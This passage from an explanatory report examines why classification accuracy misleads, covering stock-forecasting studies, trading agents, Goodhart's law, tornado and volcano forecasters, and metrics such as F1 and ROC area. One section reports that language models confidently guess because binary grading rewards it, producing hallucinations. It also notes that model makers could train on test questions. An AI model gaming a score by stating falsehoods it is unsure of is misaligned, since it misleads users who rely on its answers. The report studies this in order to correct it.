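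Weinberg writes that the best seven were those with the highest "validation accuracy", which normally means accuracy on days set aside for choosing between models. But the paper describes only a split into training days and test days. If Weinberg chose the models by their results on the test days, luck could explain most of the score. Suppose 35 people guess independently for 286 days, and the seven with the best records then vote on those same days. Their majority will be right about 59% of the time. On new days it will be right 50% of the time. (Weinberg's models often agreed with one another, which would reduce this effect.)

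Weinberg warns that the result may reflect selection bias. The accuracy estimate is also less precise than the paper suggests. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%, but 172 correct predictions out of 286 give an interval of about 54% to 66%. Always predicting "up" usually gives an accuracy close to the lower end of this wider interval.

### Right on 70% of days, winning on 47%

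Bohra and Vijay built a program that forecasts the next day's closing level of four stock indices. For the DAX, an index of large German companies, they report a direction accuracy of 70.5%. But when they simulated trading on the same forecasts, the strategy made money on only 46.6% of the days it held shares.

They explain that many of the correctly predicted rises were too small to cover the trading cost of 0.1%. That can account for only a small part of the gap of 24 percentage points. The index's volatility was 15.8% a year, or about 1% a day, so it would have moved by less than 0.1% on only about 8% of days.

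A more important reason is that the two figures come from different comparisons. Bohra and Vijay measured accuracy by checking whether each forecast was above or below the *previous forecast*, but decided whether to buy by checking whether it was above or below the *current price*. Suppose the index is at 100, the forecast for today was 97 and the forecast for tomorrow is 98. If the index rises to 101, the prediction counts as correct because both the forecast and the index went up. But a forecast of 98 implies a fall from the current price of 100, so the strategy doesn't buy.

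This could easily have happened often. The DAX forecasts were off by 1.14% on average, while the index typically moved about 0.8% a day, so a forecast of no change would usually have been closer. Forecasts with errors that large can rise and fall with the market and still be poor at predicting whether the price will rise the next day.

The strategy also never bet on falls. When it predicted one, it held cash, so a correct prediction raised its accuracy without adding a winning day. It probably held shares on few days, since its volatility was about a third of the index's. If the days it chose were about as volatile as the others, it held shares about one day in eight.

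The strategy still returned a simulated 13.3% a year after costs, compared with 10.2% for holding the index. Its total gains were 1.62 times its total losses, although it had fewer winning days than losing ones. The average winning day therefore gained about 1.9 times as much as the average losing day lost, so the strategy needed to win on only about 35% of days to break even.

### Data from the future

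The 70.5% is harder to believe than the 46.6%. Weinberg says that most prediction systems struggle to get above 55% to 57%, and Bohra and Vijay report between 70.5% and 78.3% on their four indices. One possible reason for the higher figures is data leakage, in which a program learns or predicts from information that wouldn't have been available at the time.

Gui (2024), in *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, describes a common mistake in which researchers shuffle their data before dividing it into training and test sets. The program may then learn from the seventh, eighth and ninth days before it is tested on the sixth. Gui suspects that this explains some published accuracies of 80% or 90%.

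Bohra and Vijay kept their data in chronological order, but they smoothed out noise in the prices with a method that uses later days as well as earlier ones. A simple version would replace each day's price with the average of that day and the days on either side. A third of today's smoothed price would then come from tomorrow's real price, so a program could partly infer the answer from the smoothed data.

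The paper argues that its smoothing is safe because the test period was kept out of the training data. That prevents one kind of leak, but if the whole test period was smoothed at once, each day's input would still contain information from later prices, which no trader could have known. Leaving out the smoothing increased the average error by about 19%, more than any other change tested. Either leakage or a real reduction in noise could explain this. Repeating the test with each day smoothed using only earlier prices would settle the question. Without such a test, the 70.5% is weak evidence that the program can predict the market.

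### Four trading agents

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report hit rates alongside the gains and losses needed to interpret them in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*. They work for a company that sells AI trading tools, and they studied four of its agents, which traded mainly cryptocurrencies from February to August 2026. About 82% of the 2,627 trades were simulated at live prices, and the rest were real. Each trade cost 0.09%.

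The gains, losses and break-even rates below already include this fee. The last column adds it back.

| Agent's strategy | Hit rate | Average gain | Average loss | Break-even hit rate | Average result | Result before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 55.1% | 5.02% | 4.30% | 46.1% | +0.836% | +0.926% |
| Trend-following | 50.8% | 1.20% | 1.11% | 48.0% | +0.062% | +0.152% |
| Breakout | 42.7% | 1.67% | 1.20% | 41.7% | +0.028% | +0.118% |
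| Momentum | 42.5% | 1.14% | 0.92% | 44.6% | −0.043% | +0.047% |

The breakout and momentum agents had almost the same hit rate, but the breakout agent made a little money and the momentum agent lost a little. The breakout agent's gains were larger relative to its losses, so it didn't have to be right as often. The momentum agent would have made money without the fee. It made 1,507 trades, far more than the others, and its average gain before costs was only about half of what each trade cost.

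Naja and colleagues conclude that profits depended on how far each agent's hit rate was above its break-even rate. Whether an agent made or lost money had to depend on this difference, because average profit equals the difference multiplied by W + L (the second formula above). This would be true even if all the results were luck.

Luck could explain most of these results. For every agent except the reversal one, the break-even rate lies inside the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate. Even the reversal agent's result is less certain than it looks, because the interval is calculated as if its 178 trades were independent, but the agents often held several positions at once. The breakout agent's small profit came entirely from 26 trades that were closed by something other than its own rules, mostly during a technical failure in August. Its other 323 trades roughly broke even.

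When Naja and colleagues compared each agent's months with one another, average profit correlated more strongly with the hit rate (0.88) than with the ratio of average gain to average loss (0.66). Each agent's rules for limiting losses changed little from month to month, so a higher hit rate usually meant a more profitable month. Average losses varied between agents, however, from 0.92% to 4.30%, and a hit rate of 45% would have been profitable for the momentum agent but not for the reversal agent.

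## What happens when accuracy becomes the target

So far, this report has mostly used accuracy to describe existing classifiers. People also use it to decide how to train a program, which forecaster to keep and which AI model to buy. Using accuracy this way changes the classifiers themselves, because developers and forecasters look for ways to raise it.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimizing a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four kinds, and each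 can happen to classifiers:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a hospital tries 30 tests on 200 patients each and buys the most accurate, the winner will probably do worse on the next 200.
- **Extremal:** a very high score can mean something different from a fairly high one. A tornado forecaster who is 97% accurate may know more than one who is 95% accurate, but one who is 98.2% accurate may simply never warn.
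- **Causal:** someone changes the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A developer can raise a cancer test's accuracy by adding thousands of obviously healthy people to the trial.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the measure. Forecasters who are paid for each correct answer may keep their doubts about a quiet-looking sky to themselves.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional form of Goodhart's law is unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their simplest model, the score is the true quality plus random noise that follows a bell curve. If true quality also follows a bell curve and varies as much as the noise, half of the top scorer's expected lead over the average score is luck.

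*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model to examine when optimizing a measure does harm. With bell-curve noise, it finds only a very weak effect. But if extreme errors in the measure are common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the highest scorers. The paper includes accuracy in machine learning among the measures to which Goodhart's law applies.

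Optimizing for accuracy is only part of the problem, because accuracy can rank forecasts wrongly even when nobody is optimizing for it. Always predicting "no tornado" was more accurate than Finley's tornado forecasts before anyone had used accuracy to hire forecasters or train programs. That ranking was wrong for most users because accuracy treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad.

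Yet accuracy does rank forecasters correctly by usefulness when they warn equally often about the same cases. If two forecasters each raise 100 alarms, the one with more correct alarms also has fewer false alarms and fewer misses. That forecaster is therefore both more accurate and more useful, however much harm each kind of error does.

When forecasters optimize for accuracy, it stops being a reliable sign of how much they know about tornadoes, because changing the number of alarms is easier than learning more. If fewer than half of a forecaster's alarms come true, withdrawing one at random will, on average, raise accuracy. This Goodhart effect adds to the original fault, which is that accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Goodhart's law as optimization amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.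 With accuracy, the difference may be large even before optimization, since a miss may be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Training a program to say "no"

A false alarm and a missed event lower accuracy by the same amount, so a classifier that maximizes accuracy predicts an event only when the event's probability is above 50%.

Suppose a program estimates the risk of a complication for 10,000 surgical patients, and its estimates are exactly right.

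| Risk | Patients | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 |

No group's risk is above 50%, so the most accurate rule is to predict no complication for anyone, which is right for 98.25% of patients. A hospital that thinks extra monitoring is worthwhile above a 5% risk would instead monitor the 1,000 patients in the last two groups. This would include 130 of the 175 patients who have complications, but accuracy would fall to 90.9%.

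Here the program estimates the risks correctly, and its output loses its value only when someone turns those estimates into yes-or-no answers. But if developers reward only accuracy during training, a program may never learn to tell a 40% risk from a 0.5% risk. The most accurate answer to both is "no", so telling them apart doesn't improve its score.

Developers usually train programs on a smoother measure of how good the predicted probabilities are, and use accuracy afterwards to choose between versions. The hospital can then recover the lost value by lowering the cutoff to 5%. Alternatively, developers can count each missed complication 19 times during training, which moves the cutoff to 5% automatically.

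### Choosing easy test cases

Finley could have raised his accuracy by forecasting through the winter, which would have made tornadoes rarer among his cases. A developer can also raise accuracy without changing the base rate, by choosing non-events that are easier to classify.

Suppose two programs look for cancer in scans. The better one detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of benign lumps. The weaker one detects 60% and wrongly flags 30%. Both wrongly flag 1% of scans with no lump. Each test set below has 1,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer.

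| The other 900 scans | Better program's accuracy | Weaker program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 900 benign lumps | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| 100 benign lumps and 800 clear scans | 95.2% | 92.2% |

If the weaker program's maker uses the second set and its rival uses the first, the weaker program will look better by 12 percentage points. Reporting specificity wouldn't solve this, because easy non-events raise it too. The two programs need to be tested on the same scans, preferably ones that resemble those the buyer's doctors will see. A maker can end up with an easy test set without being dishonest, because healthy people are often the easiest to recruit.

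Scores on tests of AI models also depend on the choice of questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer helped tell models apart. Most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

AI companies can also train on a published test's questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private and compares models' scores on the public and private sets. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public set, so there was no sign that the models had an advantage on questions their makers could have seen.

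### Grading that makes guessing free

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

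Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no information about. It will get about three right and 997 wrong, but it will still score higher on accuracy than a model that answers "I don't know" every time. When they asked a leading model for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

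They also examined ten well-known tests. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer containing a falsehood.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty is *t* / (1 − *t*). For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the average score from answering is then

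*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. This is the fruit grower's threshold again, with one point as the gain from acting correctly. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues admit that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They want it stated because a model can then adjust to it, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that suits one user will be too cautious or too bold for another.

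Not every wrong attempt does harm. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that when wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the companies training them have an incentive to attempt every question, but it makes an exception for work such as writing new software, where an attempt that might fail is still useful. Kalai and colleagues would add penalties to software tests too. Whether a penalty is right probably depends on how easily the user can tell that the attempt has failed. A program that crashes wastes a few minutes, but a wrong legal citation may go unnoticed and be filed in court.

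Artificial Analysis's own test reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines the test's figures with those in Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The wrong answers and the entries marked "about" are calculated from the other figures, which are rounded.

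| Model, October 2026 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 is 20 points more accurate than Argon, but it also gives about 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so their net scores are the same. Carbon is better than Fable 5.1 if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Argon is the best of the four if the harm is nine times the good. These comparisons assume that the models would guess equally often whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

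Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but they don't show how much of any real model's guessing this grading causes. They also say that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns from text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a newly trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Recent results suggest that AI companies can greatly reduce guessing but don't always sustain the reduction. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, with a modest rise in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's rate on the revised questions was 50%, but by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was also second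 only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so someone choosing a model by its accuracy would not have seen that it guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

### The queen's volcanologists

Anyone can check a language model's answers the same day, but people choosing forecasters for a rare event may have to judge them before the event has ever happened.

The blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of her volcanologists honestly look for faint signs in the lava. Others secretly follow a rule that it never erupts. The queen punishes those who raise false alarms and promotes those who confidently say all is well. After 500 years only the rule's followers are left, and then the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

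Suppose an honest volcanologist catches 80% of eruptions and gives false alarms in 2% of quiet years. That forecaster is 98.0% accurate, while "never" is 99.9% accurate. For each eruption caught, there are about 25 false alarms, so the honest forecasts are better than none if B/C is above 25. An eruption that kills everybody is surely more than 25 times as bad as a needless evacuation. (If B/C is above about 4,900, people shouldn't wait for a warning and should leave the island for good.)

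The queen is unlikely to learn this from experience. A 30-year career has a 97% chance of including no eruption. The honest forecaster has about a 45% chance of finishing with a worse record than someone who always said "never", and a 1.3% chance of finishing with a better one. Otherwise they tie.

Suppose half the volcanologists start out honest, each trains a successor to use the same method, and the queen dismisses anyone who raises a false alarm, along with their pupils. If the false alarms are independent and no eruption comes, the honest share falls to 35% after 30 years, 12% after 100, and about 1 in 24,000 after 500. This volcano has a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years. If the honest volcanologists all read the same signs, one false alarm could get them all dismissed at once.

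Honest forecasters can also respond by demanding stronger signs before they warn. The next table shows the results for the volcanologist above as the required strength rises, assuming the strength of the signs follows one bell curve in quiet years and another before eruptions. The last column gives the gain over never warning, in units of C, if an eruption matters 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

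| Quiet years with a false alarm | Eruptions caught | Accuracy | Gain per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90.0% | 847 |
| 2% | 80% | 98.0% | 780 |
| 0.1% | 42% | 99.84% | 422 |
| 0.01% | 21% | 99.91% | 205 |
| Never warns | 0% | 99.90% | 0 |

In the first four rows, the forecaster becomes less useful as its accuracy rises. The fourth version is more accurate than "never" but misses four eruptions in five.

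### Experts who all use the same rule

Alexander tells similar stories about a security guard who assumes every noise is the wind, a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin, and a futurist who says that no invention will change anything. His argument has four premises:

1. On some questions, a simple rule is right nearly all the time.
2. The exceptions matter enough that people hire experts to spot them.
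3. An expert who looks for exceptions will raise false alarms, and these are more common than the misses of an expert who doesn't look.
4. People judge experts by how often they are right, over periods too short to contain many exceptions.

Experts who quietly follow the rule will therefore have better careers than those who do the work. Alexander concludes that the money spent on the experts who follow the rule is wasted, and that their agreement makes people too confident.

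The volcano example shows how large this second effect can be. Before asking anyone, the queen should put the odds against an eruption this year at 999 to 1. If honest volcanologists make independent errors, each one who sees no danger multiplies those odds by 4.9 (98% divided by 20%), so three who agree raise them to about 118,000 to 1. If all three only follow the rule, they would have said the same whatever the lava looked like, so the odds stay at 999 to 1. A queen who mistakes them for honest experts will underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 100.

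The stories are invented, so they can't show how often any of this happens. The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because employers often have other ways to judge an expert's work. The first premise also needs checking in each case, because a rule that sounds safe may be right only nine times in ten.

### What the constant answer is good for

In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of these experts are worth having even if they always give the same answer. A shop may employ a guard mainly so that robbers, staff and the insurer know there is one. If the guard deters robbers, he helps cause the low base rate that makes "no robbers" so accurate.

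The doctor sends people home less worried and spares them needless tests. Mowshowitz calculates that she would see 160,000 patients in 40 years. If she missed three cancers, one of them untreatable, proper examinations would have helped only one patient in 80,000, and might have done more harm than good through false alarms. But three misses in 160,000 is an accuracy of 99.998%. At the 99.9% in Alexander's story, she would miss 160 serious illnesses, or one patient in 1,000, and examinations would look much more worthwhile. Reassurance can also harm a patient who is ill and then waits longer before seeking help.

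Mowshowitz also points out that a good default is useful to people who don't already have one. A new guard who thought each noise had a 50% chance of being a robber would benefit from hearing that it almost never is. The earlier finding that a constant rule has no value still holds, because it applies to people who would otherwise act on the correct base rate.

These replies show that someone can do a useful job without being a useful classifier, but they don't apply when the job is detection. A former lifeguard who commented on Mowshowitz's post estimated that someone was drowning about once in every 100,000 times he checked the pool. Always assuming that nobody was drowning would have been right 99.999% of the time, yet he and his colleagues pulled a few people out each summer.

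Mowshowitz blames the queen for the volcano disaster, because she punished warnings and so received none. His explanation agrees with Alexander's fourth premise more than it refutes it, but it suggests remedies. For example, the queen could become suspicious when nobody has raised an alarm for too long. By the rule of three, however, she would need about 150 quiet years without an alarm to conclude that a volcanologist probably warns in fewer than 2% of years.

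He also suggests a much faster test, in which the queen secretly puts something strange-smelling near the volcano and sees who reports it. An honest volcanologist who notices 80% of signs, real or planted, has only a 4% chance of missing two planted ones in a row. A poor imitation makes the test less reliable, and the rule's followers may learn to recognize planted signs. But unlike accuracy, sensitivity and every other measure based on real eruptions, the test doesn't require waiting for an eruption.

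### Would scored probabilities expose the futurist?

Mowshowitz argues that the futurist can't have the best total forecasting score, as claimed, if forecasters have to give probabilities. A futurist who gives every big change a practically zero chance will have a terrible score as soon as one happens.

Whether that is true depends on the scoring rule. Under squared scoring, also called the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under logarithmic scoring, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The table gives the average total penalty for 1,000 years of forecasts about the volcano. The last forecaster is the honest volcanologist, who now states the correct probability both with and without an alarm.

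| Forecast of an eruption | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1.000 | Infinite |
| Always 0.1% | 0.999 | 7.9 |
| 3.8% after an alarm, 0.02% otherwise | 0.969 | 5.3 |

Under squared scoring, the person who always said 0% gets a one-point penalty for one eruption, the same as for four forecasts of 50%, whatever the outcomes. Their total penalty is only about 3% worse than the skilled volcanologist's, so Mowshowitz is wrong about this score. He is right about logarithmic scoring, which gives an infinite penalty for a single wrong forecast of 0%. Even someone who always said one in a million would get a penalty of 13.8 for the eruption, far more than the other two forecasters' totals.

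The flaw in always forecasting 0% doesn't show up in either score until the first exception. In a quiet year, that forecast gets a perfect score under both, and the volcano has a 97% chance of staying quiet for all 30 years of a career. The futurist's mistake is easier to detect because he comments on many inventions at once. If he dismisses 1,000 unrelated inventions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the world, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

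## Other measures of a classifier and what each assumes

In their survey of 2024 conference papers, Flores and colleagues found that the use of accuracy varied by field. Among papers on yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, only 33.6% reported accuracy, while 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks cases. These figures come from a language model's answers, of which people checked only a handful, so the decimals shouldn't be taken seriously. Many of these papers may also have reported other measures alongside accuracy.

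Like accuracy, each of the many alternatives trades missed events against false alarms at some rate, but that rate is often hard to see from the formula.

### Scores made from the four counts

Machine-learning papers usually call predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". Finley's precision was 0.28 and his recall was 0.55. Neither measure is much use alone, because a forecaster can get perfect recall by always warning, or perfect precision by warning only when a tornado is already in sight.

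The F1 score combines the two in a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

Finley's F1 is 56/151, or 0.37, which excludes his 2,680 correct "no" forecasts. Gilbert's score, which was 23% for Finley, also excludes them and always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. Murphy notes that meteorologists reinvented Gilbert's score in 1949 and again in 1975, under new names.

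Gilbert himself thought this score fell short, because it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. He therefore proposed another, which subtracts the hits a forecaster could expect by luck. Finley raised 100 alarms and the base rate was 1.8%, so luck would have given him 1.8 hits:

(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216.

Peirce derived his score differently, by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest. The score is the share of forecasts that the infallible forecaster would have to make to produce the observed results, which is 0.523 for Finley's results. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is the Peirce score rescaled so that 0 becomes 0.5 and Finley's 0.523 becomes 0.76.

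The correlation coefficient, which machine-learning papers often name after Matthews, measures how closely the forecasts and outcomes move together when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Its formula uses all four counts:

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP stands for true positives, FN for false negatives, and so on. Finley's correlation was 0.38. Doolittle had proposed the square of this number, 0.142, in 1885.

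To see what costs these scores assume, suppose Finley had changed one more forecast from "no tornado" to "tornado". On average, this would raise his accuracy only if a tornado was more likely than not. The other scores would start to rise at lower probabilities. The probability at which a score starts to rise is, in effect, its threshold for acting, and each threshold corresponds to a benefit-cost ratio. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Finley's counts.

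| Measure | Finley | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Threshold for one more alarm | Implied B/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 50% | 1 |
| Precision | 0.28 | undefined | 0.018 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0% | no limit |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.04 | 19% | 4.4 |
| Gilbert's corrected score | 0.216 | 0 | 0 | 19% | 4.3 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | undefined | undefined | 14% | 5.9 |
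| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 54 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 54 |

(The correlation of a constant rule requires dividing by zero. People usually count it as 0.)

Finley scores higher than both constant rules on F1 and the four measures below it in the table, as his critics wanted. But the weight these measures give a miss relative to a false alarm differs by a factor of more than ten. Suppose Finley had raised 100 more alarms and five had been right.

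| | Finley's 100 alarms | With 100 more, five of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 93.4% |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gilbert's corrected score | 0.216 | 0.137 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Peirce score | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The extra alarms include 95 false alarms for five tornadoes, so they are worth having for anyone whose benefit-cost ratio is above 19. A railway company with a ratio of 50 would gain from them, and a farmer with a ratio of 10 would lose. Adding them lowers F1, Gilbert's score and the correlation despite the railway company's gain, and raises the Peirce score and balanced accuracy despite the farmer's loss. The meteorologist Köppen wrote in 1893 that no single number could express the value of a forecast without being open to criticism, and he thought Gilbert's and Peirce's scores ingenious but one-sided.

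The ratio implied by the Peirce score is always the number of non-events per event. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, it is 9,999, and few people would choose a ratio like that on purpose. The score also gets close to plain sensitivity when events are rare, according to CAWCR's teaching page.

The ratio implied by F1 depends on how good the classifier already is. One more alarm raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. That threshold is 45% for a classifier with an F1 of 0.9 and 1% for one with an F1 of 0.02. So a developer who tunes for F1 will let a weak classifier raise alarms that are much less likely to be right than those allowed from a strong one, even though a false alarm does the same harm in both cases.

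A constant rule can also get a high F1 when the event is common. Stocks rise in 74% of years, so always predicting "up" has a precision of 0.74, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.85. The gloomy forecaster who called most bad years but few good ones gets only 0.45, although only the forecaster's calls carried information. F1 also depends on which outcome is called the event. If Finley's event had been "no tornado", his F1 would have been 0.98.

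Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that F1 ignores true negatives, which in medicine are usually people spared an unnecessary treatment. They make an exception for tasks in which nobody can count the true negatives. A radiologist looking for lesions in a scan can count the ones found, the ones missed and the false alarms, but not the places without a lesion, because a scan doesn't divide into a definite number of places. F1 is more defensible for such tasks, as it is for searching an archive.

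### Measures of ranking

Many classifiers give each case a score, such as a probability, and leave the user to choose the cutoff. The measures above apply to one cutoff at a time. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for all cutoffs. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

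The ROC area can reflect information that accuracy misses. For example, the program for surgical patients gave 9,000 of them a 0.5% risk of a complication, 900 a 10% risk and 100 a 40% risk. It was no more accurate than always predicting "no", but its ROC area is 0.835.

The area under the ROC curve depends only on how a classifier ranks the cases. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its ROC area was 0.91, and would still be 0.91 if all its probabilities were divided by 100.

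The statistician David Hand raised the more basic objection that the ROC area treats the relative severity of the two errors differently for different classifiers. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, grants that the area is attractive because it needs no subjective input, but argues that this inconsistency is a serious deficiency. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, call it "fundamentally incoherent".

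Flores and colleagues give the formula behind this. If a classifier's probabilities are right, and *b* is the base rate, then

ROC area = 1 − average regret / [2*b*(1 − *b*)].

Regret is the error penalty introduced earlier, with *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss, where *c* is the user's threshold. The problem is that the thresholds used in the average are the classifier's own predictions. In the surgical example, nine patients in ten have a predicted risk of 0.5%, so nine tenths of the weight goes to a threshold of 0.5%, at which a missed complication is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. The remaining tenth goes to thresholds of 10% and 40%, and none goes to the hospital's actual threshold of 5%. A rival program that gave the same patients different risks would be judged by different penalties.

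Hand's remedy, the H measure, requires the researcher to fix the weights on different costs before comparing classifiers. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended the ROC area against Hand's criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. Knowing how people will use the scores resolves part of the disagreement. Flores and colleagues point out that a hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds has to take the most urgent patients first. If nobody knows how many beds will be free, the hospital needs a good ranking of patients, and the ROC area is a reasonable measure of that. Hand's objection applies when doctors can decide about each patient separately, which is more common.

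### Which area suits rare events

A precision-recall curve also covers every cutoff, but it plots precision against recall. Many researchers prefer the area under this curve when events are rare. To compare the two areas, suppose the cutoff is set at the score of each real event in turn. The ROC area is 1 minus the average false-positive rate at those cutoffs, and the precision-recall area is approximately the average precision at the same cutoffs.

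Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for the second. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, then on 1,000 events and 10,000 non-events. At a cutoff that caught half the events, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC curve didn't change, so someone looking only at that curve could easily overestimate how many of the alarms would be right.

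They also tested real programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. One test set had 111 of these genes among 13,555 candidates.

| Program | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.008 |

The two areas rank the programs in opposite orders. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain how this can happen and argue that the rarity of the event has little to do with which area is better. They consider the smallest improvement to a ranking, swapping an event with the non-event directly above it. Every such swap raises the ROC area by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more when it is near the top of the ranking.

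Suppose there are 100 cases, and the only two events are ranked 2nd and 20th.

| | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Events ranked 2nd and 20th | 0.903 | 0.300 |
| 2nd moves up to 1st | 0.908 | 0.550 |
| 20th moves up to 19th | 0.908 | 0.303 |

Whether the first swap is that much more valuable depends on the task. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area for tasks like choosing a few promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list matters. They recommend the ROC area for cancer screening, because the patients a screening program might miss are further down the list. By the same reasoning, a biologist who can test only a few candidates should probably choose MiRFinder, while one who wants to miss as few genes as possible may do better with RNAmicro.

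They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which the event is more common, because members of those groups are concentrated at the top of the list. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by this area improved the ranking mainly within the 5% group, and in one version made it worse within the 1% group. The evidence from four real data sets is weaker. The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the bias was clearer where the base rates differed more.

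Even so, the belief that rare events call for the precision-recall area is popular. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated this belief. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that didn't state it.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC curve hides the large number of false alarms. That is a reason to report precision at the cutoff people will use and at the base rate they will face, but it isn't a good reason to choose a classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking gets an area equal to the base rate, so on a test set that is half events, a worthless program would score 0.5, nearly five times MiRFinder's figure.

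### Calibration and proper scoring rules

To use a threshold, people need probabilities that match how often the event happens. A classifier is well calibrated if the event happens in 10% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 10%, in 40% of those to which it gives 40%, and so on. People usually check this with a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency against the predicted probability.

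Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, and its probabilities were too low across nearly the whole range.

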